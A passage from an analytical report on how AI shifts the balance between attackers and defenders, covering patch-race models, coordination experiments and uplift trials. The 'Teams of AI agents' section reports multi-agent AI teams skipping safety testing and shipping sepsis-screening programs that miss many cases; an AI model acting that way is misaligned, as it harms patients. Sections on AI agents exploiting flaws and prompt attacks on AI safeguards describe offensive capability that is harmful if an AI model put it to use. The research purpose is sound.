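The paper's estimates suggest a second cause. Based on the sum of the average waits, an attacker with GPT-4o needs about 39 weeks to build an exploit, and a defender needs about 35 to ship a patch. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 7 weeks and the defender 10. Moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview therefore makes the attacker more than five times faster but the defender only three and a half times faster. If the gains had been equal, the defender would still ship first. The estimates are uncertain because they come from five simulated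 experts, all running on GPT-5.1, that converted benchmark scores into weekly probabilities.

In this model, a head start for defenders helps more than a better AI for everyone. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers are a generation behind, losses fall from 13.2 to 9.5 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26. When there are two flaws to deal with at once, the best head start is 24 weeks. This assumes that the developer can keep the newer AI, and anything comparable, away from attackers for that long.

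Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. In the model with two flaws, up to 54 percent of attacks start this way when customers install patches slowly, and none do when everyone installs them within about two weeks. A vendor who writes patches faster therefore gets only part of the benefit if customers don't also install them faster.

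### Running out of flaws

So far there has been one flaw, or two. When a program has many, the amount of searching matters as well as who is faster. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens as both sides search more. Let the program have N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

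A(N − D)/N

up to the point where one side has found them all. Take 1,000 flaws and equal effort. If each side finds 100, the attacker expects 90 that the defender missed. If each finds 500, the attacker expects 250. If each finds 900, it is back to 90, and at 1,000 it is zero. More searching first favors the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, and later favors the defender, because few flaws are left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

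Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, in which a border has gaps until the defender has enough troops to man all of it. The pattern does not always hold for missile defense. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor hits 80 percent of the time, on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. Doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number that get through, unless the ship can fill the sky with interceptors so densely that nothing gets past, which they think doubtful.

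The software result assumes that the flaws the two sides find are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax the first and third assumptions and still get the same pattern. Correlation helps the defender, so if AI tools lead both sides to the same flaws, defense could benefit sooner.

Two other features of the model matter more for defense that takes many parties. First, an attacker who needs only one usable flaw has to find only a few flaws until the defender has nearly finished. The average is N/(N − D), which is 2 when the defender has found half of the 1,000 flaws, 10 when the defender has found 900, and 100 when the defender has found 990. Second, the model treats everyone with an interest in patching as a single defender. A flaw counts as closed once any of them finds it, although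 thousands of customers may not have installed the fix.

### Finding faster than fixing

The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is the hardest to justify, since programmers change software all the time. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) instead assumes that new flaws keep arriving and that defenders can fix only a limited number.

Suppose a company's software has 1,000 hidden flaws and new code adds 10 a month. Each month the company finds 1 percent of the hidden flaws, or 10, and fixes them all. Then AI makes the company ten times better at finding flaws, but the company can fix only 20 a month. By Faghani's equations, it finds nearly 100 in the first month. The backlog of known but unfixed flaws grows for 22 months, to about 580, and clears more than seven years after the company starts using AI. The company eventually finds only 10 flaws a month again, because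 it can't keep finding them faster than programmers create them.

By the time the backlog peaks, the total number of unfixed flaws, hidden and known, has fallen from 1,000 to about 780, because the company is fixing 20 a month instead of 10. The backlog leaves the company worse off only if known flaws are more dangerous than hidden ones. They can be, since publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) says that more disclosures could leave organizations that install fixes slowly with more exploitable flaws, while fixing hidden flaws removes them from attackers' reach. Faghani adds that an overwhelmed team sorts its work badly, so urgent repairs wait behind trivial ones.

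Faghani also simulates 260 connected systems. With discovery eight times faster, doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections by 60 percent left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. These results don't show what Faghani concludes, which is that separating systems can reduce risk more than faster repair does in networks with a few heavily connected hubs. All the inputs are invented, so even the ranking is only suggestive.

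The model also leaves out repairs that go wrong. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that fixes can introduce new flaws. If half of the company's 20 monthly fixes did so, they would add 10 flaws, and the total would stop falling. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the lack of standard quality checks also makes AI tools difficult for defenders to adopt where reliability is essential, while attackers do not face this constraint.

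### Covering every attack

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask whether a defender can ever finish securing an AI system, where an "attack" may be a prompt that gets past the safeguards. They first assume that only N attacks are possible. In each round, the defender has at least a chance ε of noticing each attack that still works. The defender fixes whatever turns up before the next round, and no later change undoes a fix.

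A given attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N survives cannot be more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of being unfinished after t rounds is at most

N(1 − ε)^t

This shrinks toward zero, so the defender finishes eventually. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 5 percent, 225 rounds are enough to be 99 percent sure. Doubling the number of attacks adds only 13 rounds, but halving ε doubles the number of rounds needed. If the defender's tests cannot detect some attack, ε is zero and more rounds will not help. This is a reason to use several kinds of test with different blind spots.

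Fixes that cover a whole family of attacks save far more time. Suppose each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random. Fixing them all one by one takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 50 equal families and one fix covers a family, fixing them all takes about 225 rounds.

The defender never finishes in this sense if the attack surface keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under similar conditions, each particular attack is eventually covered. But if the possible attacks are endless and every repair covers only a limited number, some attack is always uncovered. For example, suppose one new attack becomes possible each round and each open attack has a 5 percent chance of repair per round. An attack then lasts 20 rounds on average, and about 20 are open at any time, so an attacker can usually find one to use even though each is eventually repaired.

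### Making an attack not worth the trouble

The defender may not need to close every hole if attackers give up first. In Majumdar and Chavan's second model, the defender chooses how fast to find flaws (m) and how fast to repair the damage after a break-in (μ), so an average break-in lasts 1/μ. The attacker sees this and chooses an effort a, which finds flaws at a rate ra and costs c per unit. Access is worth v per unit of time. The attacker's expected profit is

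(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

where the middle term is the race formula again. The best choice of effort is zero whenever

mμ ≥ vr/c

If v = 4 and every other parameter is 1, the attacker makes an effort of 1 and wins half the time. If the defender doubles m alone, the attacker's chance of winning falls to 29 percent. If the defender doubles both m and μ, the attacker does not attack.

If AI also doubles the attacker's rate of finding flaws and the defender doubles only m, the attacker wins half the time, as in the simple race. If the defender doubles both of its own rates, the attacker wins 29 percent of the time. Speeding up both sides helps the defender here because faster repair makes winning the race less valuable to the attacker.

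This is encouraging, but the model has only one defender. If the same flaw gives access to 400 organizations, that access could be worth 400 times as much, and the defenders would need to be 20 times faster at both finding and repair to keep the attacker away. The model also assumes that the attacker's gains build up over time. They do for a spy who reads a company's mail, but a thief who copies a customer database in an hour has little to lose from a repair the next day.

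Deterrence may also cost more than the attacks would. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the cheapest plan leaves the attacker a 58 percent chance of success, the same as when the defender can pay only for faster finding. But it cuts the expected time under attack from 0.58 to 0.25 because the defender also spends money on repair.

### AI on one side or both

Yun and colleagues model flaws as a queue. New flaws arrive, and each leaves when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. They assume that patching capacity is fixed but that attacks increase with the number of flaws in the queue.

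In their baseline, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. They then let AI multiply the arrivals, the attacks and the patching by four. The length of the queue does not change, but exploits rise to 8.24. If AI speeds up the arrivals and the attacks but not the patching, exploits rise to 13.23 and the queue grows as well. (The published rates look too low. In a steady queue, if 20 flaws arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 17.5. The order of the three cases stays the same.)

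Yun and colleagues conclude that matching the attackers' acceleration may not be enough. But in their example where both sides use AI, attackers exploit the same share of flaws as before, and exploits rise only because there are four times as many flaws. If AI made both sides four times faster without adding flaws, defenders could patch 10 per unit of time while only 5 arrived, and exploits would fall to about 0.1. The result therefore depends on where the extra flaws come from. If AI is only finding old flaws faster, the increase should fade as fewer remain to be found, but it could last if AI is also helping programmers write four times as much equally flawed code.

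Extra patching capacity helps most near the point where defenders can patch flaws as fast as they arrive. In another of their examples, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. Defenders who can patch 100 still suffer 6.79 exploits, because flaws arrive unevenly and queues form, while those who can patch 200 suffer 0.29. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) also describes bursts of new flaws and long backlogs in real organizations, so capacity that only matches the average arrival rate will often fall short.

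*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models attackers who attract other attackers, as happens when a working exploit spreads. The number of attackers on a flaw then grows exponentially until defenders close it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if this growth rate is below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity (the patching rate minus the arrival rate). The size of an outbreak likewise depends on how fast it grows relative to the response.

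| | Baseline | AI doubles both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | unbounded |

After the doubling, patching is more than fast enough, but attackers multiply faster than defenders discover flaws. Most flaws still attract few exploits, but the average number of exploits per flaw is unbounded. This is because a few flaws go undiscovered for a very long time, and the number of attackers exploiting them grows faster than the share of flaws still undiscovered shrinks.

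"Doubling both sides" is uneven because Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers join but not the rate at which they leave, so net growth more than triples. If every rate in the model doubled, the average would stay at 34. Real attackers also run out of targets. In a second version of the model, where attackers' interest fades, the average stays finite. These objections don't change the practical advice that more patching capacity is of little use to defenders whose bottleneck is discovery. With a fixed budget, the best plan in this model makes the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity.

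### Attacks that start before the patch

Installing patches faster cannot stop attacks that happen before a patch exists. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) identified 59 flaws for which the first evidence of a patch came after the first evidence of exploitation, with a median gap of 7.6 days. These dates are rough because the exploitation date is usually the day a catalog listed the flaw, which may be well after the first attack, and the patch date is often that of a later fix by another supplier.

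Suppose attacks begin a week before the patch is released. If the median installation time is 43 days, the average organization is exposed for 69 days, and the week before the patch accounts for a tenth of that. If the median is one day, the average organization is exposed for a little over eight days, and that week accounts for most of it. Defenders who already install patches that quickly would gain more from finding flaws sooner, or from limiting what an intruder can do with one, than from installing patches even faster.

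## Laboratory games on whether many defenders can coordinate

Varian expects defenders under the weakest-link rule to settle on the best equilibrium because they all prefer it. Economists have checked this by paying people to play the game. In the best-known experiment, by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, round after round, without talking to one another. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, gives the payoff in dollars per round as

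0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

If everybody chooses 7, each student earns $1.30. If everybody chooses 1, each earns $0.70. A student who chooses 7 when anyone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. A student also earns less by choosing a lower number than everyone else. Choosing 6 when all the others choose 7 earns $1.20, 10 cents less than choosing 7.

The students' first choices varied widely. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest effort chosen. From the fourth round on, it was 1 in all seven groups. By the tenth round, 72 percent of the students were choosing 1.

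Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing. In the first round 84 percent of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. When effort had a cost again, 84 percent were choosing 1 within five rounds. Some of the same students also played the original game in pairs. Of 14 pairs who stayed together, 12 reached the best outcome. When students changed partners every round, their efforts varied without a clear trend.

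### Doubt rather than shirking

Choosing a high number is riskier in a larger group. Suppose a student is choosing between 7 and 1 and thinks the others are too. Choosing 7 earns 60 cents more than choosing 1 if all the others choose 7, and 60 cents less if any of them doesn't. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the student needs to be more than 50 percent sure of that partner. With 14 others who decide independently, the student needs to be more than 95 percent sure of each.

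Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* pooled the results of five studies that used versions of this game. The table gives each group's lowest effort in the fifth round.

| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
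| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

There are few large groups here, but they all failed, and a single extra person was enough to spoil most of the pairs' success.

This seems to contradict Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987). They expected the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn. When players chose at the same time, they made only partial progress toward the ideal. Van Huyck and his colleagues always had students choose at the same time. A player who moves second, as in Varian's version with turns, can see what the first has done and doesn't have to guess.

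The two experiments also measured different things. Nobody can free-ride when the lowest effort sets the result, so the students in the large groups were protecting themselves against somebody else's low choice. They probably didn't misunderstand the game, because nearly everyone chose 7 once effort was free. That result alone doesn't show whether they had doubted each other or were just lazy, since a lazy student also loses nothing by choosing 7 when effort is free. The pairs are better evidence of doubt, because a student who simply disliked paying for effort would have chosen low numbers there too.

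If doubt is the problem, a rule that lets a group do well despite a few low choices should help. Crawford also describes games in which a player's payoff depended on the group's median effort and on how far the player's own effort was from it. Groups of nine settled on their first-round median instead of falling to the lowest effort. One nervous player could therefore no longer bring down everyone else's effort, but a group that started with a mediocre effort stayed there.

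### Getting a group out of the trap

Paying people more for joint success can work, though apparently not because of the money. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, set up 58 "firms" of four students each in Cleveland and Barcelona. Each student chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

200 − 5 × (own effort) + B × (lowest effort in the firm)

where B is a bonus rate and 500 points were worth a dollar or a euro. At first B was 6. Moving from 0 to 10 then cost a student 50 points for certain and brought in 60 if the other three moved too, so the student had to be 94 percent sure of each of them. After ten rounds, the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the 58 firms.

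The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms. In the other ten, they paused the game and announced the same bonus again, which had no effect on the lowest effort. The raises helped. Ten rounds later, 15 of the 38 firms that had been stuck at 0 and got a raise had all four members at maximum effort, although 11 were still at 0. Bigger raises worked no better than smaller ones. Of the stuck firms, 8 of the 14 with a new bonus of 8 or 10 reached the maximum, compared with 7 of the 24 with a bonus of 14.

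A bonus of 8 still requires a student to be about 85 percent sure of each colleague, so the better odds can hardly explain the recovery. Brandts and Cooper think the raise mainly signaled that it was time for everyone to increase their effort. When they later cut the bonus from 14 back to 6, the lowest effort fell sharply but stayed above where it had started. If defenders are stuck because they doubt one another, a small, temporary and publicly announced payment to all of them may therefore do more than spending the whole budget on the defender with the highest costs, which is what Varian's model implies a donor should do.

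It also helps if people can see who is trying. In *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004), students in some four-person firms saw everyone's effort after each round, while students in others saw only the lowest. When the bonus rose from 6 to 10, effort jumped in both kinds of firm. It kept rising where students saw everyone's effort, but stalled after one round where they saw only the lowest. Students who had been above the minimum cut their effort by 75 percent more, on average, when they saw only the lowest figure. This makes sense, because a student who knows only that the minimum is still 0 cannot tell whether one colleague is keeping it there or all three are. But visibility may not be enough in large groups. Van Huyck and his colleagues showed a few of their large groups everybody's choices, and Crawford judges that this made little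 difference.

In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper let managers send messages to employees and change their bonus, and found that communication was more effective. Managers did best with simple messages in which they asked for high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain, and implied that employees were being paid well. However, Weber notes that large groups find it hard to coordinate even when they can communicate, so 400 organizations could not safely rely on a conference call.

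### Starting small

Weber tested whether groups could keep effort high by starting small and growing slowly. He used the same game as Van Huyck and his colleagues, with every payoff 40 cents lower. In all five groups that started with 12 students, the lowest effort fell to 1. Nine other groups started as pairs and added members, nearly always one at a time. The newcomers had seen the group's lowest effort in every earlier round. When these groups first played with 12 members, the lowest effort was 7 in three groups, 1 in three, and 5, 4 and 3 in the other three.

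The newcomers' knowledge seems to have been essential. Three more groups grew in the same way, but their newcomers had not seen the record, and all three were at 1 by the time they had eight members.

The evidence that growing groups slowly helps them coordinate is encouraging but limited. If each group counts as one observation, the difference between the nine informed groups and the five that started large is weakly significant (p is about 0.1). In a related experiment, Weber let four students decide how fast their groups would grow. All four grew their groups too fast, and the lowest effort fell. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

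*Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (Ranehill, Schneider and Weber, 2014) found that slow growth also did better than fast growth in a voluntary contribution game, so the benefit may not be limited to weakest-link games. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) used a weakest-link game in which larger groups could earn more and players could leave their groups and merge with others. Large groups with efficient outcomes prevailed in most communities.

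A security alliance could copy this by starting with a few reliable members and admitting others slowly. But leaving a group helps only if you can get away from the careless members, and neighboring countries can't leave each other during an epidemic. Weber acknowledges that growth doesn't help a large group that has already failed.

### Students as attackers

None of these games had an attacker, but Kovenock and colleagues included one when they tested their theory on 96 students at Purdue University. The students played 40 rounds each, half as attackers and half as defenders. The defender won 200 tokens for holding all four targets, and the attacker won 40 or 80 for taking any one. The students played two versions, one in which luck helped decide who won each target (the lottery rule) and one in which the higher spender always won it (the auction rule).

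Under the auction rule, the students attacked at most one target, as the theory predicts, in 89 percent of rounds with the smaller prize and 81 percent with the larger. Under the lottery rule, the theory predicts attacks on all four targets, but the students attacked all four in only 24 percent of rounds with the smaller prize and 32 percent with the larger. They attacked at most one in 54 and 51 percent, respectively. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on the one success they need.

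This was less clearly a mistake. Under the lottery rule with the smaller prize, attackers who struck one target could expect to earn 3.8 tokens and those who struck all four 6.7, excluding anyone who spent more than twice what the theory predicts. Including them narrows the gap, to 2.8 and 3.1 tokens, because many of the heaviest spenders struck all four targets.

Both sides spent more than the theory predicts. With the lottery rule and the smaller prize, attackers spent an average of 4.4 tokens on each target instead of the predicted 3.2, and defenders spent 19.4 instead of 16.1. The extra spending on each side canceled out, and attackers won 51 percent of the time, close to the predicted 52 percent. Defenders understood that they had to guard every target, and they covered all four in 92 percent of these rounds. But one student controlled all four defenses, so the experiment can't show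 whether four separate defenders would have done the same.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also each leave a job to the others, even when they share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much to favor safety over cost.

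With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But the gap does not always grow with capability. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

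Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Each programmer in a team wrote its own part, and teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did. They therefore discovered harm less often, and when they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it was only 4 among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted repair. This correlation does not prove that the missing checks caused the harm, and on the news task these behaviors consistently explained the gap for only one model.

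Group chats, mutual review, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification raised it by 32 points.

One agent could have tested the whole program for everybody, so this was not a weakest-link game. Checking was closer to a best shot, the rule under which Hirshleifer expected the most neglect. Naming a lead makes one agent responsible for a job that any of them could do. That suits a check that one party can do for everyone, but a lead can't install a patch on 400 organizations' servers without access to them. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

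### Hospitals, banks and states

The weakest-link games apply to real defenders only where one party's protection depends on another's. Doubt about whether others will do their part therefore cannot explain why a school was slow to patch its own print server. It better explains inaction by a hospital that shares a network with careless suppliers, or by a country deciding whether to pay for disease surveillance that its neighbors may neglect.

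The small stakes in these experiments matter less than the ratio of cost to benefit. A student in van Huyck's experiment could earn between about $6 and $35 in two hours. If every payoff were a million times larger, a player would still need a 50 percent chance that all the others will cooperate, though a cautious hospital board might want more confidence. If a precaution costs a tenth of what it brings when everybody takes it, a 10 percent chance that all the others will take it is enough. Each member of a group of 15 then needs to be about 85 percent sure of each of the others, instead of 95 percent. In a group of 400, each member still needs to be 99.4 percent sure.

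Extrapolating from a dozen people to hundreds is also risky. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* used a game about bank runs and found that when the better strategy is risky enough, the behavior of groups of ten does not predict that of larger groups.

The students in the weakest-link games all faced the same payoffs. Varian's theory predicts the best results when defenders are identical, yet large groups of these students did badly. Real defenders differ in their costs, which should make things worse, but they have remedies that most of these experiments ruled out. A rich hospital can pay for a poor one's equipment, and a bank can demand an audit before connecting to a partner. Supervisors can inspect banks and fine those that fall short, which gives the others a reason to trust them. States are closer to the students' position, because they have no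 common supervisor with that power and often have to guess what the others are really doing.

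## Controlled tests of AI in attackers' and defenders' hands

The results of the models of speed depend heavily on how much AI helps each side, and most of them assume a figure for this. Researchers can measure it in experiments by giving AI to one group and only the internet to a similar group, or by setting AI agents to attack and defend the same computer. The experiments' results go out of date quickly, so it matters which AI models the researchers used.

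### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

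Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as capable, but weak evidence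 against a doubling. A doubling would matter because, in Sotos's formula, doubling the number of capable people halves the wait for the first attack.

The five successes without AI show that some beginners can do this work with search engines and videos. But the trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project, so even the nine who finished were far from making a weapon.

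Before the results came out, specialists and people with strong forecasting records expected success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect, so they evidently think laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles.

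### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

Novices did far better with AI on tasks that required no hands-on lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and programming problems in biology, with models from about the same period. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The AI often did better alone than the novices did with it, so they were not getting the most out of it.

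A lack of manual skill may only partly explain why the laboratory novices did poorly. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the AI had often been wrong. In one step, participants only had to choose the right materials, using a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had asked for several options and later used the wrong one. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The success rate for the manual part was therefore perhaps 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count.

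According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, but such trials are slow. A co-author of the laboratory trial writes in a post for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while the participants were still working. The co-author proposes running such trials every six months.

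### Specialists with newer models

In most of the later biology tests, people write plans, which is quicker. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to plan a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Plans written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and those written with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview plans were also significantly better than those of biologists who had only the internet. Plans that Mythos Preview wrote alone averaged 4.0 failures, so the biologists seem to have added little.

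Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best plan still had two critical failures. The attacker has a weakest-link problem here, because one critical failure is enough to make the whole plan fail. Cutting the average number of failures from 6.6 to 4.3 therefore still leaves a plan that does not work. Going from one failure to none would matter far more, and a reader who sees only the averages might not anticipate that change. The groups were also small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and 6 using only the internet.

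In September 2026 Anthropic asked experts to rate a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading specialist. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught its errors, while others carried them forward. Such errors would hinder a novice attacker, but a competent one may gain a good deal. Experts who tested the earlier Mythos Preview valued its ability to condense weeks of reading across several fields into one session, work that a team might otherwise have divided.

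The same document describes a test of defense. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with a skilled AI user, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have finished without the AI. Every team had AI, so the exercise cannot show how much it contributed. The teams also did not have to carry out their plans, and protecting a real crop would require many growers to act.

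### Agents on the same machine

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, compared attack and defense in computer security by running 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. Each team had one agent defending its own computer and another trying to break into the opponent's, and both computers had the same flaws. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

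| Outcome | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Got into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders patched a vulnerability about twice as often as the attackers got in, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). But a defender who protects the company's website by shutting it down has not done the job. When Balassone and colleagues counted only defenders who kept everything running, the difference disappeared. There were too few matches to show that the two sides are equal, since the true gap could be anything from a 22-point lead for the attackers to a 14-point lead for the defenders.

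Patching a flaw also does not necessarily stop an attack. In the match records, opponents got into 8 of the 25 computers whose defenders had patched something and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing, so if anything they broke into patched computers slightly more often. Some of these break-ins may have come before the patch, and a flaw that is easy for the defender to spot is probably easy for the attacker to spot too.

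The defender could log in to its computer with full control, while the attacker had only a network address. Balassone and colleagues suggest that the defender led in patching because language models are naturally better at recognizing patterns than at inventing attacks. The defender's full access is a simpler explanation, but the experiment can't separate the two. Both sides also needed people to step in and redirect them.

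### Finding flaws and using them

Tests of single skills show how much an attacker gains from knowing where to look. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) collects several such tests. In April 2024, an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions, but only 7 percent without them. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 flaws in real software, the best agents succeeded about 20 percent of the time and also came across 34 previously unknown flaws. A 20 percent success rate is plenty for a program that can run all night on many machines.

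Those agents are old by now. R&D World reports that Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with others in a single attack chain. OpenAI gave the model special access for this test, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. In a different test with decoy targets, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 percent of runs. Astra avoided them but legitimately solved only 1.3 percent of runs. Results for the same model can therefore differ greatly between tests, even within the same year.

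Mayoral-Vilches, whose company Alias Robotics develops security agents, tested an AI defender on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. The defender contained attacks that completely took over the same robots when they were undefended. The test shows that AI can protect a device after an attack has begun, when it is too late for a patch. But two robots are a small sample, and a comparison with no defense doesn't show whether AI does better than ordinary security software.

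None of these tests covers a whole office network, where an intruder has to move from machine to machine without anyone noticing. An agent that can exploit one flaw in five might fail at a task with many such steps, or it might get past a failed step by another route.

### Messages that deceive or persuade

Tests of deception usually compare a message written by AI with one written by a person. Bengio and colleagues conclude that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. Even if the two are equally effective, the attacker gains if the AI's message costs less.

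In an invented example, one person in a thousand falls for a carefully personalized message and loses $2,000. If each message takes $5 worth of a fraudster's time, he spends $5,000 per victim and gives up. If AI writes an equally convincing message for 5 cents, he spends $50 per victim and makes $1,950. The fraud becomes profitable even though people are no more gullible than before. The cost per person reached therefore matters as much as the effect on each person, and an experiment that only compares two messages does not measure that cost.

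Defenders can use checks that don't depend on how convincing a message is. An accounts clerk who always calls back on a known number before paying will stop a fake request however well it is written. AI that writes better messages doesn't help an attacker get past that rule, though it may help them fool clerks who rely on bad spelling to spot fakes.

Political persuasion is harder to judge from experiments because participants have agreed to read the message, while a voter can scroll past it. An effect measured right after reading is an upper limit for a campaign whose messages most people ignore or soon forget. The METR post lists political persuasion among the subjects of the first large AI trials in realistic settings, many of which had messier results than earlier tests.

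### An exploit proves itself

There is a general argument that AI should help attackers first, at least in software. An attacker who runs an exploit finds out at once whether it lets him in, while a defender who installs a patch learns only that nothing has gone wrong yet.

When success is easy to check, even an unreliable AI is useful. Suppose only 2 percent of the exploits an AI writes work. An attacker who has his own copy of the target program can ask for 200, run them all and keep whatever succeeds. He has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one that works. Now suppose an AI writes patches that are correct 90 percent of the time. A defender who can't tell good patches from bad ones has a 10 percent chance of installing a bad one, even if he asks for 200 and picks from them.

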